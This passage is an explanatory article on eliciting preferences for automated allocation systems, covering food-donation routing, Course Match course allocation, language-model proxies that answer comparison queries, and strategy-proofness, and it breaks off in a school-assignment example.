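# Preference elicitation for automated allocation systems

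## Allocation systems and the objectives designers give them

An allocation system is a program that assigns scarce items or services to people by maximising a stated objective within stated limits. Hospitals use such programs to match kidneys with patients, universities to fill courses, and charities to decide which pantry receives a food donation. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes what these settings have in common: society controls or regulates the items, there are too few of them, and people have decided that a market should not determine who gets them. The decision about markets varies from place to place; Iran, for example, has a market for kidneys.

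When prices don't determine who gets what, a rule has to. In an automated system, that rule is the objective, a weighted formula the program uses to rank possible allocations. Preference elicitation means finding out what people want, usually by asking them, so that the formula isn't based only on its designers' guesses.

### The parts of an allocation system

An allocation system consists of recipients, items, feasible allocations and an objective. This division follows *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, a survey of the field by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues.

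The system's users are its recipients, the people or organisations that receive a share. They are usually a small part of the stakeholders, who include everyone the allocation affects. A food charity's stakeholders also include the shops that donate, the volunteers who drive and the staff who answer the telephone.

Some items, such as kidneys, are indivisible, which limits how a program can allocate them. A system may also treat a divisible item as indivisible lots, for example 10,000 litres of orange juice as 200 lots of 50 litres, because whole lots are easier to handle. A set of items that one user receives together, such as a term's courses, is called a bundle.

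An allocation is feasible if it satisfies the stated limits, and those limits can be the hardest part of the problem to write down. Walsh (2015), in *Challenges in Resource and Cost Allocation*, describes a project with an Australian food bank. Food arrives through the day, and staff have to start allocating it before they know what else will come. They can store some items but must hand out others before they expire. The charities that receive the food differ in size, and only some can cook. Each allocation also requires a delivery round, so a division that looks fair may be expensive to deliver.

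The objective ranks the allocations that the limits allow. Sometimes there is little to rank, as when a factory will accept any schedule that finishes every task on time. When designers do want the best allocation, Chevaleyre and colleagues note that "best" may refer to the preferences of a central body (an auctioneer's revenue, for example), to some combination of the recipients' preferences, or to both. Designers can often express the same concern as a limit or as part of the objective. For example, they could ban drives over 40 minutes or add a small penalty to the objective for each minute of driving. The ban is a strong judgement about driving, even though it looks more neutral, because no amount of need can justify a longer drive.

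### A van load of food

Suppose a charity has one van load of food and two pantries that could take it. Pantry A has a need score of 0.2 and is 10 minutes away. Pantry B has a need score of 0.8 and is 30 minutes away. The designers choose this objective:

score = need − λ × minutes

The weight λ is the amount of need that one minute of driving cancels out. Pantry A scores 0.2 − 10λ and pantry B scores 0.8 − 30λ, so B scores higher when λ is below 0.03.

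| λ | Score of A | Score of B | The van goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.10 | a tie |
| 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.70 | A |

The program can do all of this arithmetic, but λ has to come from somebody's preference. A map service provides the minutes and official statistics provide something like the need score, but neither source gives an exchange rate between the two. Letting the program search for the λ that gives the highest score would not help. Every minute of driving lowers the score, so the search would always end at zero, however much the charity values its volunteers' time. Borrowing a value from another charity is also unsafe unless both use the same scales. If need ran from 0 to 100, for example, the tipping point would be 3 instead of 0.03.

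The example simplifies a real case. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that serve people in need. Dispatchers on its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, and each handled over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives favour wealthier recipients. Longer drives reach recipients in greater need, but they take more of volunteers' time and make volunteers harder to recruit. Lee and colleagues argue that no balance between keeping drives short and serving greater need is fundamentally right, and that optimisation alone cannot determine one. The skewed distribution suggests that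 an organisation that has never discussed λ is probably still applying some value of it.

### Why the objective needs a source

Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that economic theory, and the AI research that builds on it, takes an agent's preferences as given. For a long time AI researchers could do this because they worked on games such as chess and Go, whose rules define the player's goal. Designers of a system for use in the world have no such rules, so they must specify what the system is to maximise.

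Conitzer's examples show how a designer's natural first choice of objective can go wrong. A classifier that maximises the share of cases it gets right may discriminate against some groups, and a social media feed that maximises positive feedback may polarise its readers. He adds that a better formula may not be enough, since designers may also need to reconsider whom each part of the system acts for.

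The contrast with economics is sharpest for the weights. A pantry's preference for tinned food over fresh is a taste in the traditional sense, and the designers' job is to discover it without changing it. But λ describes how the charity as a whole will act, and there may be no settled fact about that until the designers write it down.

They do not start from nothing, however. Das points out that most objectives in use come from economics and computer science, typically the sum of everyone's welfare, while institutions have rationed organs, school places and military service for generations by other principles. Political philosophers study those principles under the name of local justice, a term Das takes from a 1992 book by the political theorist Jon Elster. "Local" means that the ethics of one setting need not carry over to another. Das argues that any allocation system has to answer four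 questions:

- How do its designers define and measure a good outcome?
- How do they predict what would happen to different people under different allocations?
- How do they find the best allocation within the limits that justice or fairness sets?
- What incentives does the system create, and how might people manipulate it?

Preference elicitation is mainly relevant to defining a good outcome and to incentives. Designers need records and statistics, rather than surveys of priorities, to predict whether a family would stay housed with a given kind of help.

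Elster's principles differ on what counts as a good outcome. Suppose one place in a programme would raise Ana's welfare from 1 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, Ben's from 4 to 8, or Cara's from 8 to 9. Ana gets the place if it goes to the person in greatest need, Ben if it goes to the person who would gain most, and Cara if it goes to the person who would end up best off. Das finds all three principles in use. Most homelessness services in the United States look for the most vulnerable people, battlefield medics treat those whom treatment will help most, and some selective public schools take pupils who are already exceptional. Institutions also use lotteries, queues, quotas and influence.

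None of these principles is best everywhere, and efficiency alone does not settle the choice. Transplant services commonly put sicker patients first, even where operating earlier on healthier ones might produce better results overall. According to Das, this is because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. In the pantry formula, the need score already commits the charity to a version of "greatest need", and λ only sets how far the charity will drive to meet it. A designer who thought that food should go where it does the most good would have to replace the need score, because changing λ would not correct it.

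Asking people for their preferences has risks too. Das describes the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis. It relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which leaned towards economic status and reflected its members' biases. A program that learned its weights from that committee would have reproduced those biases.

### Three things designers may want to learn

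"What people want" covers three kinds of information, and a question that obtains one of them can miss the others.

A preference over one's own share is a user's ranking of the items or bundles they might receive. For example, a charity without a kitchen wants food that is ready to eat, and it is the authority on what it wants. Designers need to ask each user for this preference because users' circumstances differ.

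A priority judgement is a view of who ought to be served first, usually among people other than the person answering. Drivers and donors can be asked whether pantry A or pantry B should get the van, just as pantries can, and a sample of stakeholders may be enough. Kidney exchange programs, which match patients with other patients' willing donors, face the same sort of question about patients. Because they set priorities, these systems also differ from much of the theory of fair division, which, as Das notes, typically treats all claimants as equally deserving and studies how to satisfy their preferences.

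Designers may also want to know what overall pattern of allocation people favour. Suppose one plan leaves two pantries with welfare levels of 9 and 1 over a month, while another leaves both at 4. A utilitarian objective adds the levels and selects the first plan (10 against 8). An egalitarian objective uses only the lower level in each plan and selects the second (4 against 1). The Nash product multiplies the levels and also selects the second (16 against 9). A person can firmly prefer one plan without knowing which pantry would get which level.

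*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) tests whether a program can recover such a pattern from examples, using models of 18 stakeholders' views from the 412 Food Rescue project. In one version, the program learned from numerical welfare values with noise added. In another, it learned from noisy comparisons between two lists of utilities, and more noise led to larger errors. The results are evidence about what a program could learn from people who already have a consistent pattern in mind, but they don't show whether people have one.

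One person can hold views of all three kinds, so the wording of a question matters. If the manager of pantry B says that the van should come to B, this may be a judgement about priority or a request. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by using invented recipients. Their web application generated two organisations at random, and they asked people which should get the donation. They also left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted assumptions about the race, age or gender of the people served. A manager could still favour imaginary pantries that resemble his or her own.

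### Ordinal and cardinal preferences

Preferences can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal preferences only rank the options, such as bread before milk and milk before rice. Cardinal preferences give each option a value, which also shows how much better one option is than another. The ranking can be worked out from the values, but not the reverse. Chevaleyre and colleagues add that a ranking gives no basis for comparing people. Two users may both rank bread first even though one is desperate for it and the other barely cares.

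The difference matters in practice when users receive bundles, because the order just given doesn't determine whether a user would prefer the bread alone or the milk and rice together. A user who values the bread, milk and rice at 10, 3 and 2 would prefer the bread, 10 to 5, but one who values them at 10, 8 and 7 would prefer the milk and rice, 15 to 10. Both calculations assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. This assumption is common in the literature but often untrue of real bundles.

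Designers accept the ambiguity because, as *Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) notes, ordinal preferences are relatively easy to state. One cautious response is to look for a "necessarily fair" allocation, which is fair under every set of additive values that matches the reported orders. The drawback is that one known procedure of this kind works only for two users, and even then it may have to discard some of the items.

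Twenty items make over a million possible bundles, too many for any user to rank or score. A system therefore needs a reporting language, a format in which people state their preferences, that is concise enough to use but expressive enough to describe those preferences adequately.

Ranking the criteria is not enough to set the weights in an objective. A stakeholder who says that need matters more than driving time has not given a value for λ. Asking for the number directly does not work well, since few people have ever thought about need points per minute. Conitzer sees the same difficulty in asking for the value of saving a patient, because it is unclear what units the answer should be in. He suggests asking for relative judgements, for instance that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another.

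A comparison query requires even less of the person, who only has to choose between two options. Each answer is ordinal, but several together can be used to estimate a cardinal weight. A stakeholder who sends the van to pantry B has a λ below 0.03, provided that the formula describes how he or she thinks. If the same stakeholder then chooses pantry C, with a need score of 0.5 and 10 minutes away, over pantry D, with a need score of 0.8 and 40 minutes away, 30λ must be more than 0.3, so λ is above 0.01. The two answers place λ between 0.01 and 0.03, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

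### From answers to allocations

In projects of this kind, the designers usually choose the features that the objective may use, ask people questions, fit a model to each person's answers, combine the models, and then let the program optimise.

For 412 Food Rescue, Lee and colleagues drew the features from earlier interviews, keeping the factors that stakeholders mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They ended with eight, including travel time, the poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. The system cannot give weight to a fact that is missing from its data, however many people think it important, and much of what matters about a pantry on a given day is local knowledge that the data do not record.

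Each participant then answered 40 to 50 comparison queries in a session of about an hour. The researchers used the answers to fit a linear model for each person, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The pantry formula is a linear model with two features, weighted 1 and −λ. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear models predicted best and were the easiest to explain.

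The accuracy of such models is less certain than the early reports implied. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), some of whose authors worked on the food project, reports an accuracy of roughly 90% in predicting comparisons, and many participants answered up to 100 queries. When Lee and colleagues later tested the models of 14 participants on 50 new comparisons each, accuracy ranged from 56% to 94% and averaged about 83%. Guessing would score 50%, so at least one participant's model did little better than chance.

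*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to combine many people's preferences into one rule. Designers can pool everyone's raw answers and fit a single model. They can fit a model for each person and have the models vote on every decision, as the food project did. Or they can merge the personal models into one set of weights and reuse it for every decision. When a rule is reused, a group whose view loses on one delivery may lose on all the others for the same reason.

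In the last step, the program scores the feasible allocations and returns either the best one or a short list. At 412 Food Rescue, dispatchers saw the top twelve recipients and made the final choice.

The mechanism is the rule that turns people's reports into an allocation. Distinguishing it from the objective matters because people respond to the mechanism. Suppose the charity settles on a λ of 0.035 and accepts each pantry's reported need. If pantry B reports honestly, it scores −0.25 and loses to A's −0.15. If B claims a need of 0.95 instead of 0.8, its score rises to −0.10 and it gets the van. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles have misstated their circumstances to get a better score.

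## Asking people what they want for themselves

Asking users what they want is manageable when each will receive a single item, because a user choosing among 25 courses has only 25 options to compare. It is much harder when users receive bundles, because a bundle can include or leave out each item. With m items there are 2^m possible bundles, so 25 courses make 33,554,432.

Course allocation is a well-studied version of the problem. Universities have limited seats in each course and, for fairness, do not sell them. Students care about combinations of courses as well as single courses. Two courses may support each other, or they may overlap so much that nobody would want both.

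### Why nobody can report everything

Rules about course loads reduce the number of possible schedules. If every student takes exactly five of the 25 courses, 53,130 schedules remain. A student who looked at each one for ten seconds would still need about 148 hours. With 100 courses, and still five per student, there would be more than 75 million schedules.

A mechanism might try to avoid asking about every bundle by asking only about those that matter for the final allocation. In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved a limit on such shortcuts in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as showing that, for arbitrary value functions, full efficiency (the allocation with the highest total value) requires an exponential number of bids. (An LLM, or large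 language model, is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The number of possible bundles of m items, 2^m, also grows exponentially. It doubles with each new item, so ten more items multiply it by 1,024.

Few people have arbitrary preferences, in the sense that their value for one bundle tells you almost nothing about their value for another. A student who values a schedule at the sum of its courses' values can report everything in 25 numbers, one per course. People who care about only a few combinations can be brief too. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical procedure for bidders of this kind, which uses value queries and demand queries. A value query asks what one bundle is worth. A demand query gives a price for every bundle and asks whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle to the one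 on offer. For a bidder who cares about ten combinations of 25 items, the procedure needs at most about ten demand queries and 250 value queries to learn every value exactly. That is far fewer than 33 million questions, but still far more than most people would answer.

Full efficiency is also a demanding standard. If a university would accept a good allocation instead of the best one, it has to test how much worse off its students are when they submit short reports.

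The result means that no form, questionnaire or conversation can be short and also guarantee the best allocation whatever people want. If the report is short, the system has to fill in the values the user left out. It will get them right only if the user's preferences follow the pattern the designers assumed.

### Three reporting languages

Each reporting language assumes a different pattern of preferences. The simplest language is a ranked list, which is enough when a user will receive one item from it. When users receive bundles, a ranking of single items doesn't always show which bundle they prefer, as in the earlier example of bread against milk and rice.

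Item scores are more informative, but they give people no way to report that one item is worth more to them when combined with another. Suppose a student gives Statistics 60 points, Negotiation 55 and Forecasting 50. If the program adds up the scores, Statistics with Negotiation is worth 115 and Statistics with Forecasting 110. The student may still prefer the second pair, because the statistics would help with the forecasting.

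Scores with pairwise adjustments let a student report that two courses are worth more or less together than separately. The student can add 20 points for taking Statistics and Forecasting together, which raises the pair's total from 110 to 130, or subtract points from a pair whose content overlaps. The best-known example of such a reporting language is in Course Match, a mechanism that several American business schools use. Students give each course a base value from 0 to 100 and can also enter an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses.

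| Reporting language | Entries for 25 courses | What a student cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 25 | How much better one course is than another, or any effect of combining courses |
| Item scores | 25 | Any effect of combining courses |
| Scores with pairwise adjustments | Up to 325 | Effects that need three or more courses |

The gap in the last row can lead to a bad schedule. Suppose three courses together earn a certificate worth 90 points to a student, while any two of them earn nothing extra. Adjustments of 30 for each of the three pairs give the set of three its 90 points, but they also add 30 points to each pair on its own, which the student would not get. If one of the courses is full, the program may assign the other two because of those 30 points. Without the adjustments, it would undervalue the set of three.

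Designers could add entries for groups of three courses, but 25 courses make 2,300 such groups. A more expressive language also requires more work from people, and it helps only if they do it.

### How Course Match turns scores into schedules

Budish, Cachon, Kessler and Othman described Course Match in 2017. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania adopted it first, and Columbia Business School also uses it. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works and its shortcomings.

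The underlying idea is approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which Budish proposed in 2011. The program simulates a market in which all students have nearly the same amount of artificial money. It looks for prices at which every student can have the best schedule that he or she can afford, while the number of students who want each course roughly equals the number of seats. Students do not bid or see a shop. They enter their scores, and the program does the buying in these steps:

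1. It gives each student a budget between 1 and a figure slightly above 1.
2. It sets a trial price for every course.
3. For each student, it finds the schedule with the highest total score among those that fit the budget, the timetable and any prerequisites.
4. It counts how many students want each course, compares the totals with the seats available, and tries new prices until the mismatch is small.
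5. If some courses still have too many students, it raises the price of the most oversubscribed course, and repeats this until every class fits its room.
6. It raises all budgets by a fixed percentage and lets students, one after another, buy seats that are still free.

A small example shows why the budgets differ slightly. Priya and Tom each need two courses out of four, and each course has one seat. They have the same preferences: 90 points for course A, 50 for B, 40 for C and 20 for D. If their budgets were also the same, they would want the same schedule at any set of prices, so the program could never fill all four seats. Suppose instead that Priya has 1.02 and Tom has 1.00, and the prices are 1.01 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.50 for C and nothing for D. Priya's best affordable schedule is A and D, worth 110 points. Tom cannot afford A, so his best is B and C, worth 90 points, which fills the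 remaining two seats.

Tom would rather have Priya's schedule. But if she gave up course A, she would have only D, which is worth 20 points to him, and he would no longer want to swap. Budish proved that the method has this fairness property in general. If one student envies another's schedule, removing a single course from that schedule is always enough to end the envy. The method is approximate because no efficient mechanism for this problem, except a dictatorship, can also be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

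The program calculates the mismatch in step 4 from the error in each course. For a course with a positive price, the error is the number of students who want it minus the number of seats, so both shortages and empty seats count. For a free course, only shortages count. The program squares these errors, adds them up and takes the square root. Budish showed that there are always prices that keep the result at or below √(σm)/2, where m is the number of courses and σ is the smaller of m and twice the largest number of courses a student may take. With 25 courses and schedules of up to five, σ is 10 and the limit is about 7.9. One course with seven students too many would satisfy it, and so would an error of one seat in every course. The limit does not grow with the number of students, so it matters less in a large school. Steps 5 and 6 are needed because even a small shortage matters in a classroom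 with no room for extra chairs.

Finding the prices used to take about a day on a large computing cluster, because the program has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every student each time it tries new prices. A search method that Budish and colleagues published in 2023 finds them on an ordinary laptop in under ten minutes. On every real data set so far, it has matched students to seats exactly, so the last two steps had nothing to correct.

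If Tom's scores don't match what he wants, the program will buy him the wrong schedule, however good the prices are.

### What students got wrong in the laboratory

Before Wharton switched to Course Match, Budish and Kessler tested it in a laboratory experiment, which they published as *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* They compared it with Wharton's existing mechanism, the Bidding Points Auction, in which students spend points on courses. On average, students were happier with their schedules under Course Match, and they considered it fairer. Budish and Kessler concluded that students could report their preferences "accurately enough to realize the efficiency and fairness benefits".

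According to Soumalias and colleagues, the average student entered a base value for only half of the 25 courses. Students could make 300 pairwise adjustments but made 1.08 on average, and the median student made none. There was also evidence that the values they did enter were inaccurate. About 16% of students would have preferred a different schedule, and the median difference in value for those schedules was 13%.

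The adjustments may be missing because most students valued courses more or less separately and so had little to adjust, or because finding the pairs that mattered was too much work. Soumalias and colleagues favour the second explanation but acknowledge the first. The missing base values are harder to excuse. A blank could mean that a student did not want the course or never considered it, and the program has no way to distinguish the two.

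These findings are compatible with Budish and Kessler's conclusion. The reports were good enough for Course Match to beat the old mechanism, which is what Wharton needed to know, but not to give every student the best schedule available at the prices. Roughly one student in six noticed a better one. A longer form seems unlikely to help, since students had already left most of the existing one empty. It seems more promising to ask each student a few extra questions whose answers are likely to change that student's schedule.

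### Choosing the next question

Soumalias and colleagues designed an extension of Course Match in which students compare schedules. Students first fill in the usual form. The program fits a separate model to each student's entries to predict how much that student would value any schedule, and calculates provisional prices. Students then choose between pairs of schedules. The program updates the models with their answers and uses the final models in place of the original scores. The comparisons are optional, and students who skip them are treated as they would be under ordinary Course Match.

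Comparisons are easy to answer, but the program still has to choose which schedules to compare. It can compare the student's favourite so far with the affordable schedule that has the highest predicted value. This is better than choosing pairs at random, which would waste most of the questions on schedules that the student does not want or cannot afford. But if the student still prefers the favourite, the program has learned about only that one pair.

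Soumalias and colleagues adopted a method that keeps a list of the schedules the student has already compared, sorted from most to least preferred. To place a new schedule, it first asks the student to compare it with the one in the middle of the list. Suppose the list contains seven schedules. If the student prefers the new one to the fourth, they must also prefer it to the fifth, sixth and seventh, so the next question compares it with the second. Three answers are enough to place it. Sorting ten schedules this way takes at most 25 answers and settles the student's preference between all 45 possible pairs. If each new schedule were compared only with the favourite, 25 answers could settle as few as 25 pairs.

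A worked example in the paper shows how a few answers can correct a bad report. A student wants two of four courses and has a budget of 1. Courses 1 and 2 cost 0.6 each and courses 3 and 4 cost 0.3 each, so she can afford any pair except 1 and 2.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Schedule chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
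| Values she reports | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

Each of her original scores is off by at most ten points, but together they lead to a schedule worth 25 points less than the best one she can afford. She first compares the two schedules with the highest predicted values, courses 2 and 4 (122 points) and courses 1 and 4 (120). She prefers the second, so the model raises the score for course 1 and lowers the score for course 2. She then compares courses 1 and 3 with courses 1 and 4, and her answer corrects the other two scores. Two more comparisons change nothing. The final scores are still not her true values, but they put the affordable schedules in the right order, which is enough for the program to buy the best one.

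In the full mechanism, the model is a neural network with two built-in assumptions: an empty schedule is worth nothing, and an extra course never makes a schedule worse. The second assumption is reasonable where students can drop courses they do not want. The network is trained first on the form, with settings that limit overfitting, and then on the comparisons, which the designers expect to be more reliable. For each comparison, it converts the difference between the two schedules' predicted values into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model of paired choices.

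In simulations, ten queries per student raised average student utility by 7% to 11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%. Even one query helped. The larger gain for the worst-off student makes sense, because the students with the worst schedules include those whose reports misrepresented their preferences most.

The researchers simulated the students in these tests and set their error rates to match Budish and Kessler's data. That is a better basis than invented error rates, but it only covers mistakes on the form. In a later paper, Soumalias and colleagues note that the mechanism loses half its benefit if students answer 16% of the comparisons wrongly. They cite earlier work to argue that real students' answers will be nearly perfect. This seems optimistic for five-course schedules, because the program concentrates on schedules with high predicted values, and some of these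 will be close enough in value for a student to hesitate.

### Letting a language model answer the questions

Answering ten or twenty comparisons is still a chore. A language-model proxy would answer them for the student, using a written description of what he or she wants. One sentence of free text can also cover a whole category of options. A student who writes that laboratory sessions should be in the morning has stated a preference about every laboratory course in the catalogue, and the form may well have no box for that kind of preference. A food pantry could write that it has no freezer, and the statement would apply even to donations that nobody has listed yet.

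Soumalias and colleagues tested such a proxy for course allocation in 2025. They report that, in simulation, a single free-text description raised the value of a student's courses by 19.3% over the form alone. Their earlier mechanism, in which the student answered 20 comparison queries, raised it by 14.2% in the same simulation.

All the students in this test were simulated, and every course had unlimited capacity. The researchers gave a language model each student's numerical values, including which courses went well together, and told it to write a detailed first-person paragraph describing the student without exact numbers. A proxy then read the paragraph and answered about 300 comparison queries, and the system trained its model of the student on those answers.

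Each of these choices probably makes the proxy look better than it would in practice. The model that wrote the descriptions was given the student's complete preferences, whereas Budish and Kessler's students left half the form blank. People who overlook courses on a form may also overlook them when writing a paragraph. Capacity was unlimited, so every student could have any five courses, and the test measured how well the system found a student's favourites. In a real allocation, many students cannot get their favourites, so the system has to identify the best of their less preferred schedules.

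The two percentages also make the comparison with the older mechanism look more decisive than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the proxy's gain runs from about 13% to 26%, which includes 14.2%. The proxy improved the outcome in 74% of runs and made it worse in the other 26%. The gain also depends on how bad the original reports were. When the researchers halved the severity parameter for students' mistakes, the gain fell to 3.9% and was no longer statistically significant. If real paragraphs are as informative as the simulated ones, a proxy could still save students effort, because one paragraph did about as well as 20 answers.

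The proxies chose the schedule that the student would have preferred about 72% of the time. They reached this level only with a template that made them list the courses in each schedule, match them against the description and check for complements and substitutes before choosing. Without the template, accuracy was about 60% and the 3.3% gain was not significant. To see how much accuracy mattered, the researchers also replaced the language model with a program that gave correct answers at a fixed rate.

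| Correct answers | Change in value compared with the form alone |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

A proxy that is right slightly more often than a coin toss can therefore do harm, because its answers override a form that was already fairly informative. The real language model, at about 72%, gained less than the artificial one at 70%. The difference may be chance, since the confidence intervals just overlap. It may also be because the artificial errors were independent. A language model that misunderstands a sentence may make the same mistake in every comparison where that sentence matters, and such mistakes do not cancel out.

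Huang and colleagues tested proxies in auctions, where, unlike in course allocation, bidders pay for what they receive, but the designers still have to learn people's values for bundles. Their simulations used three settings (electronics, jams and chutneys, and scooters and bicycles) with six items in each. They created 27 bidders in nine groups of three. A language model wrote a description of each bidder's tastes and answered questions as that bidder. Six items make only 64 bundles, so the researchers could work out every bidder's value for each bundle and calculate the best possible allocation.

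They compared several proxies by how many exchanges with each bidder an auction needed to reach 75% of the highest possible total value. The classical procedure, which uses only value and demand queries, needed about ten, as did a language model that only chose among the same kinds of query. The number fell to four when the model also estimated the values of bundles it had not asked about, and to two when it began with one open question in ordinary language. So the reduction came from filling in missing values, and a better choice of structured queries contributed little.

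In an auction, an estimate that is too high could make a bidder overpay, so Huang and colleagues had the proxy reduce its estimates to 75% of the original figure. They also built a hybrid that uses the language model for the first ten rounds, then switches to the classical procedure and gradually phases out the estimates. The hybrid came close to a bidder's true values sooner than the classical procedure, but it took about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly. This would be a sensible compromise for designers who want a quick first answer and are willing to keep asking when the stakes justify it. The study assumes that bidders tell their proxies the truth, and the researchers left tests with people to future work.

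### What happened when real people wrote the descriptions

For an experiment in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) recruited 781 people through Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks for researchers. Each participant wrote a paragraph telling a friend which Prolific tasks to choose for them and which to avoid. They then ranked 50 realistic tasks, which lasted from 5 to 45 minutes and paid between $10 and $20 an hour. They could earn a bonus for writing a paragraph that agreed with their rankings.

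The rankings were poor evidence of what people wanted beyond their favourites. The interface showed the 50 tasks in random order, and fully ranking them from such a start takes about 39 moves on average. The participants' final lists were only about 19 moves away from the order they started with. Most people had moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest where it was. MBA students who ranked 31 companies for a semester-long project also left their lists partly unsorted, even though they had days to decide and knew that the ranking would determine their project.

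The written descriptions contained information that a ranking would not. One participant had no microphone or webcam, and another avoided anything about animals after seeing distressing material in an earlier task. A language model used each description to give the 50 tasks values between 0 and 1. The researchers also told the model which task the participant had ranked first, to fix the top of the scale. The resulting order was much closer to the participant's own ranking than a random order would be, and closer still for people who had put more effort into ranking.

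To find out which source of information led to better matches, the researchers placed each participant in two simulated markets of 50 people. In the congested market, the other 49 wanted similar tasks. In the uncongested market, they wanted different ones. Each market assigned tasks in three ways:

- Random serial dictatorship put people in a random order and gave each of them the best remaining task according to their own ranking.
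- A job application game gave people the one task they had applied for, with a random draw if several people had chosen it.
- The Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism, an artificial market that needs cardinal preferences, used the language model's values.

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned. Each saw the tasks that the three mechanisms had assigned to them in one of the markets, without being told which mechanism had assigned which task, and chose the one they liked best. Choosing among three tasks is easy, so these answers are better evidence of what participants wanted than the long rankings.

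In the uncongested condition, about 45% chose the task from the application game, about 35% chose the one from random serial dictatorship, and the remaining fifth or so chose the language model's match. In the congested condition, the language model's share rose substantially and the game's share fell to around 30%. Rusak and colleagues conclude that participants prefer matches based on the language model when competition is strong. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the most popular choice under congestion was random serial dictatorship, which relied on people's own unsorted rankings.

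The study also used one mechanism for the language model's values and another for the human rankings, so a participant's choice could reflect the mechanism as much as the source of the preferences. Using the same mechanism for both would be a clearer test. The application game's popularity also does not reflect the risk of ending up with nothing, because some participants got no task from it and so had only two tasks to choose from.

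Rusak and colleagues point out a limitation of the experiment that may work against the proxy. Even in congested markets, 67% of participants received a task from their own top ten through at least one mechanism, and people had sorted the tops of their lists carefully. A proxy should be most useful lower down, where people had stopped sorting, but the experiment seldom assigned tasks from there.

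*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay in the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, describes a newer experiment by the same three economists, in which people wrote about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. With longer lists, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, while the written descriptions worked better. If that holds up, the case for a proxy depends on the number of options. A pantry choosing among eight kinds of food could rank them without a proxy.

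The essay also reports its own simulation, in which customers look for tradespeople. Its authors expected a language model to help mainly by asking follow-up questions, but most of the improvement came from the model's ability to interpret the customer's original text. Huang and colleagues found something similar with a single open question, although both results come from simulated people, who answer more readily than real ones.

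*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment outside allocation whose design would also suit allocation systems. Participants chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs from the prompt, another predicted them from the person's past choices, and the participants made the new choices themselves. An allocation version could compare predictions from a pantry's written description with predictions from its record of accepted and refused donations.

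The experiment also gives an idea of how often written instructions are unusable. Of the 296 people who completed it, six wrote prompts that revealed nothing about their preferences. The researchers excluded another 23 who had pasted text into the box and so might not have written it themselves. A system that relied on descriptions would need another way to ask these people what they want.

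## Whether people gain by answering truthfully

Better questions and proxies help only if people want to describe their preferences accurately. Sometimes they do better by misreporting, as the pantry did when it overstated its need and got the van. Whether people can gain by misreporting depends on the mechanism.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Formally, let P be a person's true preferences, P′ any other report they could submit, and R the reports of everyone else. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every person and every possible P, P′ and R, the person likes the result of submitting P at least as much as the result of submitting P′. Economists also say that telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Because the condition holds for every R, whether or not the reports in it are honest, people do not need to guess what others will do.

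### Two ways to assign three pupils

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each and three pupils apply.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil 1's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Pupil 2's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Pupil 3's preferences | Y | X | Z |
| Priority order at X | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 |
| Priority order at Y | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 | Pupil 1 |

Under immediate acceptance, pupils apply to their first choices, and each school fills its seats in priority order. These admissions are final. Pupils without a seat then apply to their next choice, which considers them only if it still has room.

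If everyone is honest, pupils 1 and 2 apply first to X and pupil 3 applies first to Y. X admits pupil 1 and Y admits pupil 3. Pupil 2 has the highest priority at Y but applies there too late, and ends up at Z. If she lists Y first instead, Y admits her ahead of pupil 3. Misreporting gets her a school she prefers to Z, so immediate acceptance is not strategy-proof.

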